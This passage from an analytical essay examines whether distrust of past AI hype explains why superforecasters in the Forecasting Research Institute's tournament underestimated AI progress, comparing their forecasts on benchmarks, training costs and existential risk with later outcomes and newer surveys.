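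Even resolving the METR question would not bring the groups very close. FRI illustrated this with two participants, Blake and Yael, whose forecasts of existential catastrophe were 0.20% and 22.9%. If METR made the finding, Blake's forecast would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap from 22.7 points to about 30. If it made no such finding by the deadline, Yael's forecast would fall to 19.4% and Blake's would barely change, narrowing the gap to about 19. Combining their views gives a 22% chance of a finding, so they should expect a gap of 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. They should therefore expect their disagreement to shrink by roughly one point, or 5%, by 2030.

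Differences over near-term AI progress mattered surprisingly little. The groups disagreed strongly about some developments. Concerned participants gave a 15% chance that the computation needed for the best performance on a major benchmark would fall a hundredfold within one month, while sceptics gave 2%. But the sceptics' median was higher on questions about AI coding (70% against 65%) and AI solving new mathematical problems (20% against 10%). Learning that AI had done either would hardly change sceptics' forecasts of catastrophe, with a median of 0.12% in both cases.

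Those answers weaken the idea that sceptics stuck to their forecasts because they thought AI progress was mostly hype. The sceptics gave them in the weeks after GPT-4's release, so the answers don't show what superforecasters thought in 2022. But by spring 2023, some of the most sceptical XPT participants expected AI to gain impressive new abilities and were still unconcerned about extinction.

### Slow change and the burden of proof

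The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely in the longer run. FRI asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%.

The past-hype argument can therefore explain little in the second study. If an existential catastrophe from AI requires such a system, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.12% and then became certain that the system would exist by 2100 would raise that forecast only to 0.12/0.9, or 0.13%. This calculation ignores timing. A system built in 2095 would have only five years to cause a catastrophe before the deadline, compared with 60 years for one built in 2040. Some sceptics expected a late arrival. One, whom FRI calls James, wrote that AGI was "much harder than experts think, and will take longer". The past-hype argument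 has the same conclusion, but James's comment doesn't mention failed predictions.

The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as intelligence to do severe harm, and that people would still have to do many awkward tasks. Sceptics also expected society to notice and respond to danger.

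The two sides' forecasts were much closer when they covered a longer period. Sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that at least one of several terrible outcomes would happen within 1,000 years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population because AI had the wrong goals, and a collapse in human well-being. The sceptics placed most of their probability after 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this substantial evidence that different expectations about the long run explain part of the disagreement.

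The last explanation FRI examined was a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which made extinction within a human lifetime look very unlikely. Concerned participants more often started from the history of other species, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents when they arrived. They were also more willing to rely on theories with several steps. Mathers pointed out that FRI had not checked whether these participants reasoned this way about other subjects. If they trusted long arguments only about AI, they might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to.

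Like the past-hype argument, a belief in slow change uses history to cast doubt on dramatic forecasts, but it draws on how quickly the world has changed in the past rather than on people's predictions about AI. A superforecaster could accept that every recent AI forecast had been too cautious and still think that societies take a long time to change.

In the final survey, the sceptics' argument closest to an appeal to past hype came from Blake. Blake wrote that the concerned group spent too much time imagining disasters based on theories with "little bearing on reality", and added "See: Y2K". Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, was a failed prediction of disaster, whereas the XPT teams had mostly written about failed promises of progress. It is also a doubtful example of needless alarm, because programmers had spent years correcting the fault before the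 deadline. Stella, a concerned participant summarising the sceptics' case, used a broader reference class, writing that long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts, without direct evidence, often turned out to be wrong.

Commenting on the study in 2024, Sanders described the sceptics' position in terms of the burden of proof. AGI had never existed, nor had a technology that could kill everyone, and no supply chain had ever run without people. Sceptics could point to the whole historical record, while concerned participants had to explain why the future would differ from it. He thought the concerned group might have relied on theories with several steps because their position required it, regardless of which kind of argument they preferred.

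The historical record supports the sceptics less on extinction than on most subjects, because human forecasters will always find that humanity has survived so far, whether the danger ahead is large or small. The other items on Sanders's list don't have this problem, but several describe technology that people are trying to build, and its absence so far doesn't show how soon they will succeed.

Mathers agreed with Sanders about why the concerned group argued as it did, but didn't think this excused it. He thought that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the lack of a simpler argument doesn't make a complicated one more reliable. He was more impressed by the short argument that if people create agents more powerful than themselves, those agents may end up in charge. He considered this a kind of base rate drawn from the history of colonialism and empire.

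## The AI progress forecasts compared with what happened

By mid-2025, AI had advanced further than most XPT participants expected on all four of the capability questions that FRI could score. The Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes by then for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that presumably counts each deadline separately. For three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, it published the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

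| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they too underestimated AI progress.

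### From percentiles to a probability

FRI collected forecasts of quantities as percentiles, so participants did not state these probabilities directly. On training costs, for example, Hadshar reports that each participant gave a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile. A forecaster whose 75th percentile is $50 million thinks there is a 75% chance that the true figure will be lower. The probability of any one exact benchmark score is close to zero, so the figures in the table make most sense as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual result.

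Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster's 75th percentile for the best MATH score is 80%, their 95th percentile is 92%, and the actual best score is 89%. The simplest way to estimate the probability they gave to a score of 89% or more is to draw a straight line between the two percentiles. The actual score is (89 − 80)/(92 − 80) = 0.75 of the way along that line, so it falls at the 75 + 0.75 × 20 = 90th percentile, which implies a probability of 10%. A smoother curve would give a slightly different answer.

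The choice of curve matters more when the result falls outside the stated percentiles. If the best score had been 94%, the forecaster's answers would show only that they gave a score that high less than a 5% chance. Continuing the line from 92% to a perfect score would put the chance at 3.75%, but nothing the forecaster wrote supports that figure. The superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad probably has this problem, since it is lower than the lowest percentile that FRI usually asked for. It is safer to say that they gave gold by 2025 less than a 1 in 20 chance.

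All eight probabilities are below 50%, so on this reading both groups' typical forecasts were too low on every benchmark and too late on the Olympiad. The size of the error varied a great deal. The AI experts' forecast for QuALITY was hardly a failure, because their 43.5% means that the result was only a little above the middle of their forecasts.

If forecasters are well calibrated, results are equally likely to fall at any percentile of their distributions, so figures like those in the table should average about 50% over many questions. For four independent questions, the chance of an average of *a* or less is (4*a*)⁴/24, as long as *a* is no more than a quarter. With each group treated as one forecaster, this formula gives about 0.1% for the superforecasters' average and 4% for the experts'. But the questions were not independent, because improvements in language models raised the scores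 on all of them. If the results had been perfectly correlated, they would count as a single result, and the chances would be about 10% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The true chances lie somewhere in between, so the superforecasters' record on these questions looks poor, while bad luck could more easily explain the experts' record.

### The benchmark scores

When the XPT began, the best MATH score had just jumped from about 7% to 50.3%. It had reached 69.6% by June 2023, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI. On 1 January 2025 it was 94.8%, according to the result of Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* (2021). The best system's error rate had therefore fallen by about 90% since the summer of 2022.

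The best MMLU score rose even faster, from 67.5% in June 2022 to 86.4% in June 2023, only eight months after XPT participants submitted their last forecasts.

Both 2023 scores fell near the middle of Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts, so *The AI Risk Spectrum* oversimplifies when it describes them as another case of forecasters expecting too little. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* explains that Steinhardt recorded those forecasts and the reasoning behind them on 17 July 2022, while the XPT was under way. The information available that summer was therefore enough to forecast the next year's scores well. The XPT participants had the harder task of forecasting further ahead.

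Another group of forecasters made the opposite mistake on QuALITY and expected too much progress. elifland's *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022) asked Metaculus users to forecast the top AI score on the benchmark's most difficult questions, with points deducted for the AI's wrong answers. The community forecast was 80.6, and the result on 1 January 2025 was 69.7. The 80.6 probably dates from when the question closed, so these users had seen more than two years of progress that XPT participants had not, and some of them may have overcorrected. A lower-than-expected score can also mean that few developers ran the test, as happened with some earlier Metaculus questions that Charles Dillon examined.

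### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad awards medals to school pupils, so FRI counted gold-level performance by an AI system, which it dates to July 2025. That month, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the contest's six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that this was just enough for gold.

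Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks the result revealed little about new mathematical ability. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If the contest had included a second problem as hard as the sixth, both companies might have missed gold, and the XPT question would have stayed open for at least another year.

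Luck of this kind affects when the question resolved more than it excuses the forecasts. If Epoch AI is right, AI systems were already close to gold level before the contest began, and the superforecasters had also thought that unlikely. If AI had first won gold in 2026 or 2027, their forecast for 2025 would have been correct, but it would still have been a poor description of how fast AI was improving.

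### Why participants expected cheap training runs

Question 46 was how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median was $35 million for 2024 and about $100 million for 2030. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would double every 8.4 years, which puts the 2050 median at about $300 million. The median for all experts was $60 million for 2024. Too few AI specialists answered for FRI to analyse their forecasts separately.

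Several teams thought training costs had stopped rising. Team 337 wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years" and placed AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, in the same range as the much later language model PaLM. Team 341 calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on an earlier trend, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million.

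That trend came from a 2018 OpenAI analysis, in which the computing cost of the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months, or grew roughly tenfold each year. Team 341 noted that if the trend continued to 2023 or 2024, the largest runs would cost $200 billion, more than even the biggest companies could pay. The team was right that the trend had to end, but costs could still rise a long way first. A hundredfold increase from $10 million would bring the cost to only $1 billion. Later analysis, available by 2023, suggested that the cost doubled about every six months, which would take it from $10 million to $160 million within two years.

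Other teams expected developers to run short of text. Team 336 cited DeepMind's results with its language model Chinchilla, which suggested that developers had been building models too large for their training data. The team concluded that there would not be enough data to best train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It therefore expected developers to build smaller models and use less computing, and thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Someone on team 340 agreed that text systems might be "hitting a wall" but doubted this would last long, because developers could turn to other material such as video.

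Team 336 also pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and expected cheaper computing and better algorithms to reduce training bills. Cheaper computing reduces those bills only if developers don't buy much more of it. Some members of team 340 did not expect companies to earn much from additional spending.

The teams also recorded good arguments for higher forecasts. Team 336 mentioned strong competition between companies with "deep pockets", and team 343 expected spending to grow as AI products began to earn money, although its own median for 2024 was only $25 million. Team 338 explained the disagreement most clearly. Forecasters who gave low numbers started from the cost of existing projects and multiplied it by a modest amount. Those who gave high numbers followed Ajeya Cotra in asking how much a technology company would be willing to pay if AI proved valuable, and expected spending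 to grow quickly towards that limit.

During the tournament the experts lowered their forecasts and the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. The experts had started much higher and moved further, so discussion brought the groups closer mainly by making the experts less accurate. It is usually sensible to move towards teammates who seem equally well informed, and these teammates offered precise figures about recent costs, while the argument for higher spending depended on what companies might decide to do.

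### What training runs actually cost

Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 in 2022. If so, the largest training run passed the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024, $35 million, in the year they made it. Participants couldn't have known this because OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4, but the question covered unreleased models, and the forecasters gave little sign of having allowed for them. Cotra had expected secret runs to cost two to eight times as much as public ones. Adjusting the superforecasters' median by that much would give $70 million to $280 million.

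Epoch AI estimated the cost of the largest run of 2023 at $60 million, which was the experts' median forecast for 2024. It assumed that spending would then grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied growth of 6% to 11%. At Epoch AI's rates, the cost would reach $80 million to $115 million in 2024 and pass the superforecasters' 2030 median by 2025 at the latest. These later figures are extrapolated from the 2023 estimate, not based on what companies paid.

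Participants had some reason to doubt the highest forecasts. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion by 2025 looked too high in 2023, when it was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate, and Cotra had already become less confident in it in 2022. But participants overcorrected, and their forecasts barely exceeded what developers were already spending.

The forecasts for the price of processing power (question 47) were also out of date by 2023. The superforecasters' median implied that a dollar would buy about 7 × 10¹⁷ calculations in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the best hardware available in 2023 was about 4.2 × 10¹⁸, which is six times as many and outside the forecasters' 90% range. Some participants had used old data and predicted, without knowing it, that future prices would be higher than current ones. Better data would have corrected that error even if their attitude to AI had not changed.

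Superforecasters were more hopeful about algorithms. Their answers to question 48 implied that the computation needed to train an image classifier would halve every 1.6 years, faster than the 2 to 3.5 years in Cotra's model. But Cotra was forecasting progress on a much broader task and expected narrow tasks to improve faster. Epoch AI's analysis of past progress, published in December 2022, found a halving time of about nine months, so even the superforecasters' forecast may have been too slow.

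Errors in these inputs affect longer-run forecasts. When FRI put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the median date for AI that would transform the economy moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the assumed growth in spending accounted for more of the change than any other input. In a similar model from Epoch AI, the superforecasters' inputs gave 2065 and the experts' gave 2052, compared with 2036 for Epoch AI's own inputs. Participants had not endorsed either model, so these dates are not their forecasts. The dates indicate how much later a forecaster who accepted such a model would expect this kind of AI if they believed that training runs would stay cheap.

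### Harder tests and newer forecasts

The best AI systems score near 95% on MATH, too high for the benchmark to tell them apart, so researchers have moved to harder problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped Epoch AI write FrontierMath, whose problems typically take specialists hours or even days, according to Epoch AI's *The benchmark*. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI systems had reached 94% by September 2026, as Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

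FrontierMath problems have known answers that a computer can check. First Proof, a project organised by mathematicians, uses questions that arose in its contributors' research and requires written proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes a test in which several AI systems attempted ten such questions from a wide range of fields and referees examined the solutions. The best system got six or seven of the ten basically right in June 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. Four years earlier, the best system got half of a set of school competition problems wrong.

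People making newer forecasts had seen this progress, but many still expected too little. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but also expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that developments they promised within six months generally took six to 18 months.

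A survey of forecasts for 2025 produced more mixed results. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software, participants predicted a best score of 88% and the result was 81%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their prediction was too low. The organisers recruited mainly through AI Digest's social media account and newsletter. The participants tended to expect advanced AI fairly soon, but their forecasts were not consistently too high.

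### The questions that resolve in 2030

Participants also forecast the largest training run, the price of processing power and the efficiency of image classifiers for 2030. FRI will be able to score those answers alongside forecasts of American spending on computer research, the share of the US economy from software and information services, and the proportion of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. The economic questions should help show whether AI's high test scores have led to wider changes.

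The question on advanced AI will resolve early if a single system meets all four of its conditions. If such a system appears before 2030, the date will be well outside the superforecasters' 90% range, which began in 2035, and near the edge of the AI experts' range, which began in 2029.

Hadshar gives median forecasts of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from AI experts that Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists by 2030. If he has, the result would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one (0.99/0.91), because both groups thought that outcome more likely.

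## Whether distrust of hype explains the low forecasts

Distrust of hype probably helped make superforecasters' AI forecasts lower than experts', but it can't explain most of the error, because the experts also expected too little progress.

Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than AI experts on all four capability questions that FRI has scored. Several teams cited failed AI predictions, and McCluskey remembered many superforecasters dismissing recent progress as more hype. But superforecasters also differed from AI experts in how much they knew about machine learning and in how often they had been around people who expect advanced AI soon. Either difference could have lowered their forecasts even if nobody had considered AI's history of hype.

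The AI experts' results suggest a rough limit on how much superforecasters' own habits can explain their low forecasts. Unbiased forecasts would average about 50% on FRI's measure. Superforecasters averaged 9.7%, or 40.3 points too low, and AI experts averaged 24.6%, or 25.4 points too low. If whatever misled the experts misled superforecasters equally, it accounts for 63% of the superforecasters' shortfall, and habits peculiar to superforecasters could explain at most the other 37%. These percentages come from only four related results, and they would understate the effect of distrust if some AI experts were also wary of hype in their own field.

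Experts' forecasts of spending on AI training were also low. Hadshar reports that their answers implied growth of 5.7% to 19.5% a year, well below the rates Epoch AI assumed.

The remarks about past hype that FRI published all concern AGI or extinction, and the teams gave other reasons for expecting training runs to be cheap. But a forecaster who already thought AI was overhyped might have accepted those reasons too easily, so distrust could have affected the forecasts without appearing in the rationales. It could have affected the benchmark forecasts in the same way.

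### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

The XPT's climate questions show what happened when superforecasters were more cautious than experts about a different kind of technology. The Forecasting Research Institute has scored forecasts of the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and of the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
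|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, but superforecasters were closer on both. On hydrogen, superforecasters were off by $3 per kilogram and experts by $4. On carbon capture, superforecasters expected 32 times the actual amount and experts expected 60 times.

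On these questions and the four about AI capabilities, superforecasters expected less technological progress than the experts did. They were therefore more accurate than the experts when the experts had expected too much progress, and less accurate when the experts had expected too little. A general habit of forecasting small changes would produce this pattern even if superforecasters gave no thought to AI winters or Kurzweil's predictions.

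The comparison is weaker evidence against a broader version of the past-hype argument. Team 337 wrote that technology predictions generally tend to be too optimistic, and a forecaster who believed this would have lowered forecasts for both hydrogen and AI. Two climate questions can't distinguish that belief from simple attachment to the status quo, because either would lead to the same forecasts.

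A general rule of discounting forecasts about technology also gives no guidance on how large the discount should be. Superforecasters would have needed to divide their carbon-capture forecast by 32 but raise their forecasts for MATH and MMLU. To know which correction to make, they needed information about the particular technology, such as how quickly developers were building carbon-capture plants or how much AI systems improved with more computing power for training.

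### Accuracy on all the questions

Although superforecasters did poorly on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the experts performed equally well across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. If scores follow a bell curve, that is roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

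Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall, so the superforecasters, who did worse on AI, presumably did better on other subjects. The caution that hurt them on AI helped them on climate technology and may have helped on other subjects too. Neither group's overall record can therefore show whether the superforecasters were right to discount claims about AI.

FRI also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. FRI attributes the rules' success partly to its questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

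The no-change rule resembles an extreme version of the past-hype argument, since it ignores every promise of progress. Its good score shows the appeal of doubting every dramatic forecast, because the doubter will usually be right. But the rule would have predicted that the best MATH score would stay at its mid-2022 level, which was little more than half of what AI had reached by January 2025. Success on questions about rare events is weak evidence that a method can forecast a quantity that is already changing fast.

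The trend rule also ignores promises, but it uses measured progress. Participants could have started from the same trends and adjusted them for anything else they knew or suspected. Since they did no better than the rule, their adjustments didn't improve their forecasts on average. This counts against adjusting a measured trend merely because people have exaggerated before. Extrapolation is still difficult. A straight line through the MATH scores of 2021 and 2022 would have passed 100% before the end of 2023, and several teams thought training costs were flat because they relied on old figures.

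The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule. Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not a mistake that most people share, such as expecting AI progress to slow down.

FRI had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views of long-run risk to trust. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and found no significant relationship between accuracy and estimates of any long-run risk. So neither the superforecasters who put the risk from AI far below 1% nor the people who put it at 20% can cite better short-run accuracy as support.

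This result is also weak evidence about the past-hype argument. If distrust of hype had lowered both people's benchmark forecasts and their estimates of extinction risk, those with low risk estimates should have scored worse on the AI questions. But only four of the 38 resolved questions were about AI capabilities, so good scores on questions about nuclear weapons or hydrogen could easily have hidden the effect. Comparing risk estimates with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be a better test.

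### What superforecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

Superforecasters have made many more AI forecasts since seeing ChatGPT and its successors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a series of monthly surveys that FRI began in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and employees of leading AI companies. It also has about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first surveys, about twice as long as the experts.

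Superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly on 69% of the 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%. Many of these forecasts concern the same question at different dates, so the comparisons are not all independent.

One of the largest gaps was over driverless taxis. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. FRI estimated that their share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. Reaching 20% from there would require growth of about 105% a year, and reaching 8% would require about 76%, so a modest disagreement about the yearly rate was enough to produce very different forecasts six years ahead.

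Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales from recently approved American drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. People have made large promises about AI in drug discovery too, so these superforecasters did not discount every heavily promoted use of AI equally.

On FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the groups gave similar forecasts, and both were too low. The table shows the experts' forecasts, with the figure that the median expert gave only a 25% chance of exceeding:

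| End of year | Experts' median | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| 2027 | 55% | 70% |
| 2030 | 75% | 93% |

The best score at the end of 2025 was about 41%, near the edge of what the typical expert considered likely. By September 2026 it was 94%, above even the upper figure for 2030. We would expect errors to grow this quickly if people had underestimated the rate of progress, whatever their reason.

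Forecasts of programming ability also proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 hard problems, and that GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than earlier models had solved between them. A quarter of superforecasters had predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

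By spring 2026 the superforecasters were no longer clearly the more sceptical group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May that repeated a question from the first survey about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Answers were on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, closing about half the gap between them.

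Survey respondents also forecast when most of the expert panel would agree that AGI existed. AGI meant AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that this agreement would come before 2100. If it did, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than experts did. The survey's forecasts show that being a superforecaster does not by itself make someone expect AGI later than experts do. The comparison does not measure how much any individual's forecast changed, because the questions defined the technology differently and the panels had different members.

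Both groups still underestimated near-term progress. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task an AI system can complete with 80% success, based on the time the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and experts expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a score of just over three hours for a new Anthropic model.

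Superforecasters also gave an earlier date than experts, 2028 rather than 2030, for when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. The benchmark compares AI forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected to FRI's description of them as "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many expected an early win for AI partly because of how the test works. The test includes many questions on weather, sport and financial data, and AI developers get repeated attempts. These superforecasters expected the score to rise quickly but doubted that it would mean much. A similar view in 2022 would have led them to forecast high benchmark scores and a late date for AGI.

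### Past hype among the newer reasons

LEAP participants still cite past hype, most clearly about driverless cars. Murphy and colleagues report that many people with low forecasts mentioned the industry's history of broken promises, and one called the technology "absolutely notorious historically for overpromising and snail-like progress". This argument is better grounded than most of the XPT versions because it concerns one product and a series of missed launch dates. Participants also gave practical reasons, including high costs, bad weather and the difficulty of adapting the cars to each new city.

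Other panellists used missed predictions to dismiss the leaders of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive had forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, which one expert called "a fantastic dud". Another complained about Elon Musk's promises of self-driving cars. Some people who gave low forecasts for AI investment compared the boom with the dot-com bubble of 2000.

Murphy and colleagues present these highlights as reasoning from experts. If so, experts share the superforecasters' distrust of past promises, and it may have lowered the experts' forecasts in 2022 too. But Murphy and colleagues give no count of how often each group made the argument.

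People with low forecasts on FrontierMath mostly gave technical reasons. They thought that the fastest progress was over, that high-quality mathematical training data was scarce, or that language models could not do creative mathematics. Some doubted that companies would keep trying to improve their models at mathematics. As in the XPT, people cited past hype when they argued about sweeping claims and commercial products, but gave more specific objections when they made low benchmark forecasts. Those objections proved wrong or much less important than people had thought, but forecasters could hold them without any view about earlier promises about AI.

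Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped the Forecasting Research Institute run LEAP, took hype into account and still made a high forecast. He explains his reasoning in the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. One question asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested that his company might be about 18 months from solving one. The most important consideration in Mayland's forecast was whether Hassabis was exaggerating.

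He then did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had failed and asking why. It could have been too high because he believed too much of the AI hype, or too low because he assumed that a problem hard for people would be hard for machines. He thought an underestimate was more likely, because AI was already helping mathematicians and would not get worse. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the median forecast of either superforecasters or experts.

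He gave only 2% for 2027 because the prize rules require two years to pass after a solution is published, not because he doubted AI. An AI solution to one of the problems appeared in September 2026, too late to meet that requirement by the end of 2027.

Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis in 2027 was also low, at 2.2%, against about 7% for the median expert. He reached it by doubling the 2024 share every year, and he thought experts had paid too little attention to regulation and the work of expanding from city to city. The same calculation gave 17.3% for 2030, more than double the superforecasters' median, so distrust of Musk seems an unlikely reason for his low 2027 forecast.

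### Low forecasts from people who expected fast progress

Benjamin Todd's forecasts help test whether distrust of hype caused the low forecasts, because critics had accused him of believing too much hype. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That August he joined the LEAP panel, where he made his FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026. AI exceeded that forecast within months.

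Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether it would return to its earlier pace, so many of his forecasts assumed a pace in between. He also misjudged how scores grow from a low level. If a score is doubling at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% implies a later rise from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 10% to 12%. Both errors lead to low forecasts even in people who don't particularly distrust AI companies. He had corrected them by the end of 2025, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate.

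Todd's scoring of other forecasters fits this explanation, because AI researchers also made some very large errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, some 28 years too late. Todd himself had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

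Cautious forecasts did better on the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd thinks they were right. But superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies had already reached $100 billion in July.

Epoch AI found that forecasts were much more accurate in the AI Digest survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030. Respondents predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI on open-ended machine-learning problems, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 12.6 points too low.

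The AI Digest participants answered around the start of 2025, several months before the LEAP experts predicted 31% on FrontierMath for the same date. The AI Digest participants were more willing to expect rapid progress, which probably helped them. But their survey's organisers had updated it to include OpenAI's reported score of 24% for its o3 model, while LEAP participants saw a more recent figure of 19% from Epoch AI's own tests. The lower starting point may explain some of the LEAP experts' larger error.

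In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 gave lower benchmark forecasts than those who expected it sooner, but their overall accuracy was similar, if slightly better. People can therefore be sceptical about AGI and still make good short-run forecasts, at least if they follow AI closely.

Even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach only $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which many participants multiplied by two or three. The corrected starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold from there. An old figure and a low growth rate had also made the XPT forecasts of computing prices and training costs inaccurate, so those 2022 errors could have occurred without any distrust of hype.

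### How to isolate the effect

FRI could test the past-hype explanation with the XPT's individual records, which link participants to their forecasts and comments. Two or more readers would mark where participants cited failed AI predictions and where they gave other reasons, such as cost or lack of data. The readers should not see the participants' forecasts, because knowing that a forecast was low could lead them to read distrust of hype into an ambiguous sentence.

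FRI could then compare people who made the argument with others in the same group who answered the same questions. If distrust of hype lowered benchmark forecasts, those who expressed it should have predicted lower scores on MATH and MMLU than other superforecasters with similar knowledge of AI. If their hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts were also unusually cautious, the cause is more likely to be a general doubt about technological change.

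The timing of each forecast would also help show whether distrust of hype led to low forecasts. Participants first answered alone, before any discussion. Someone who began with a low number and mentioned hype later may have been defending a forecast reached for other reasons. There would be stronger evidence that the argument had an effect if a participant lowered a forecast just after a teammate brought up failed predictions about AI.

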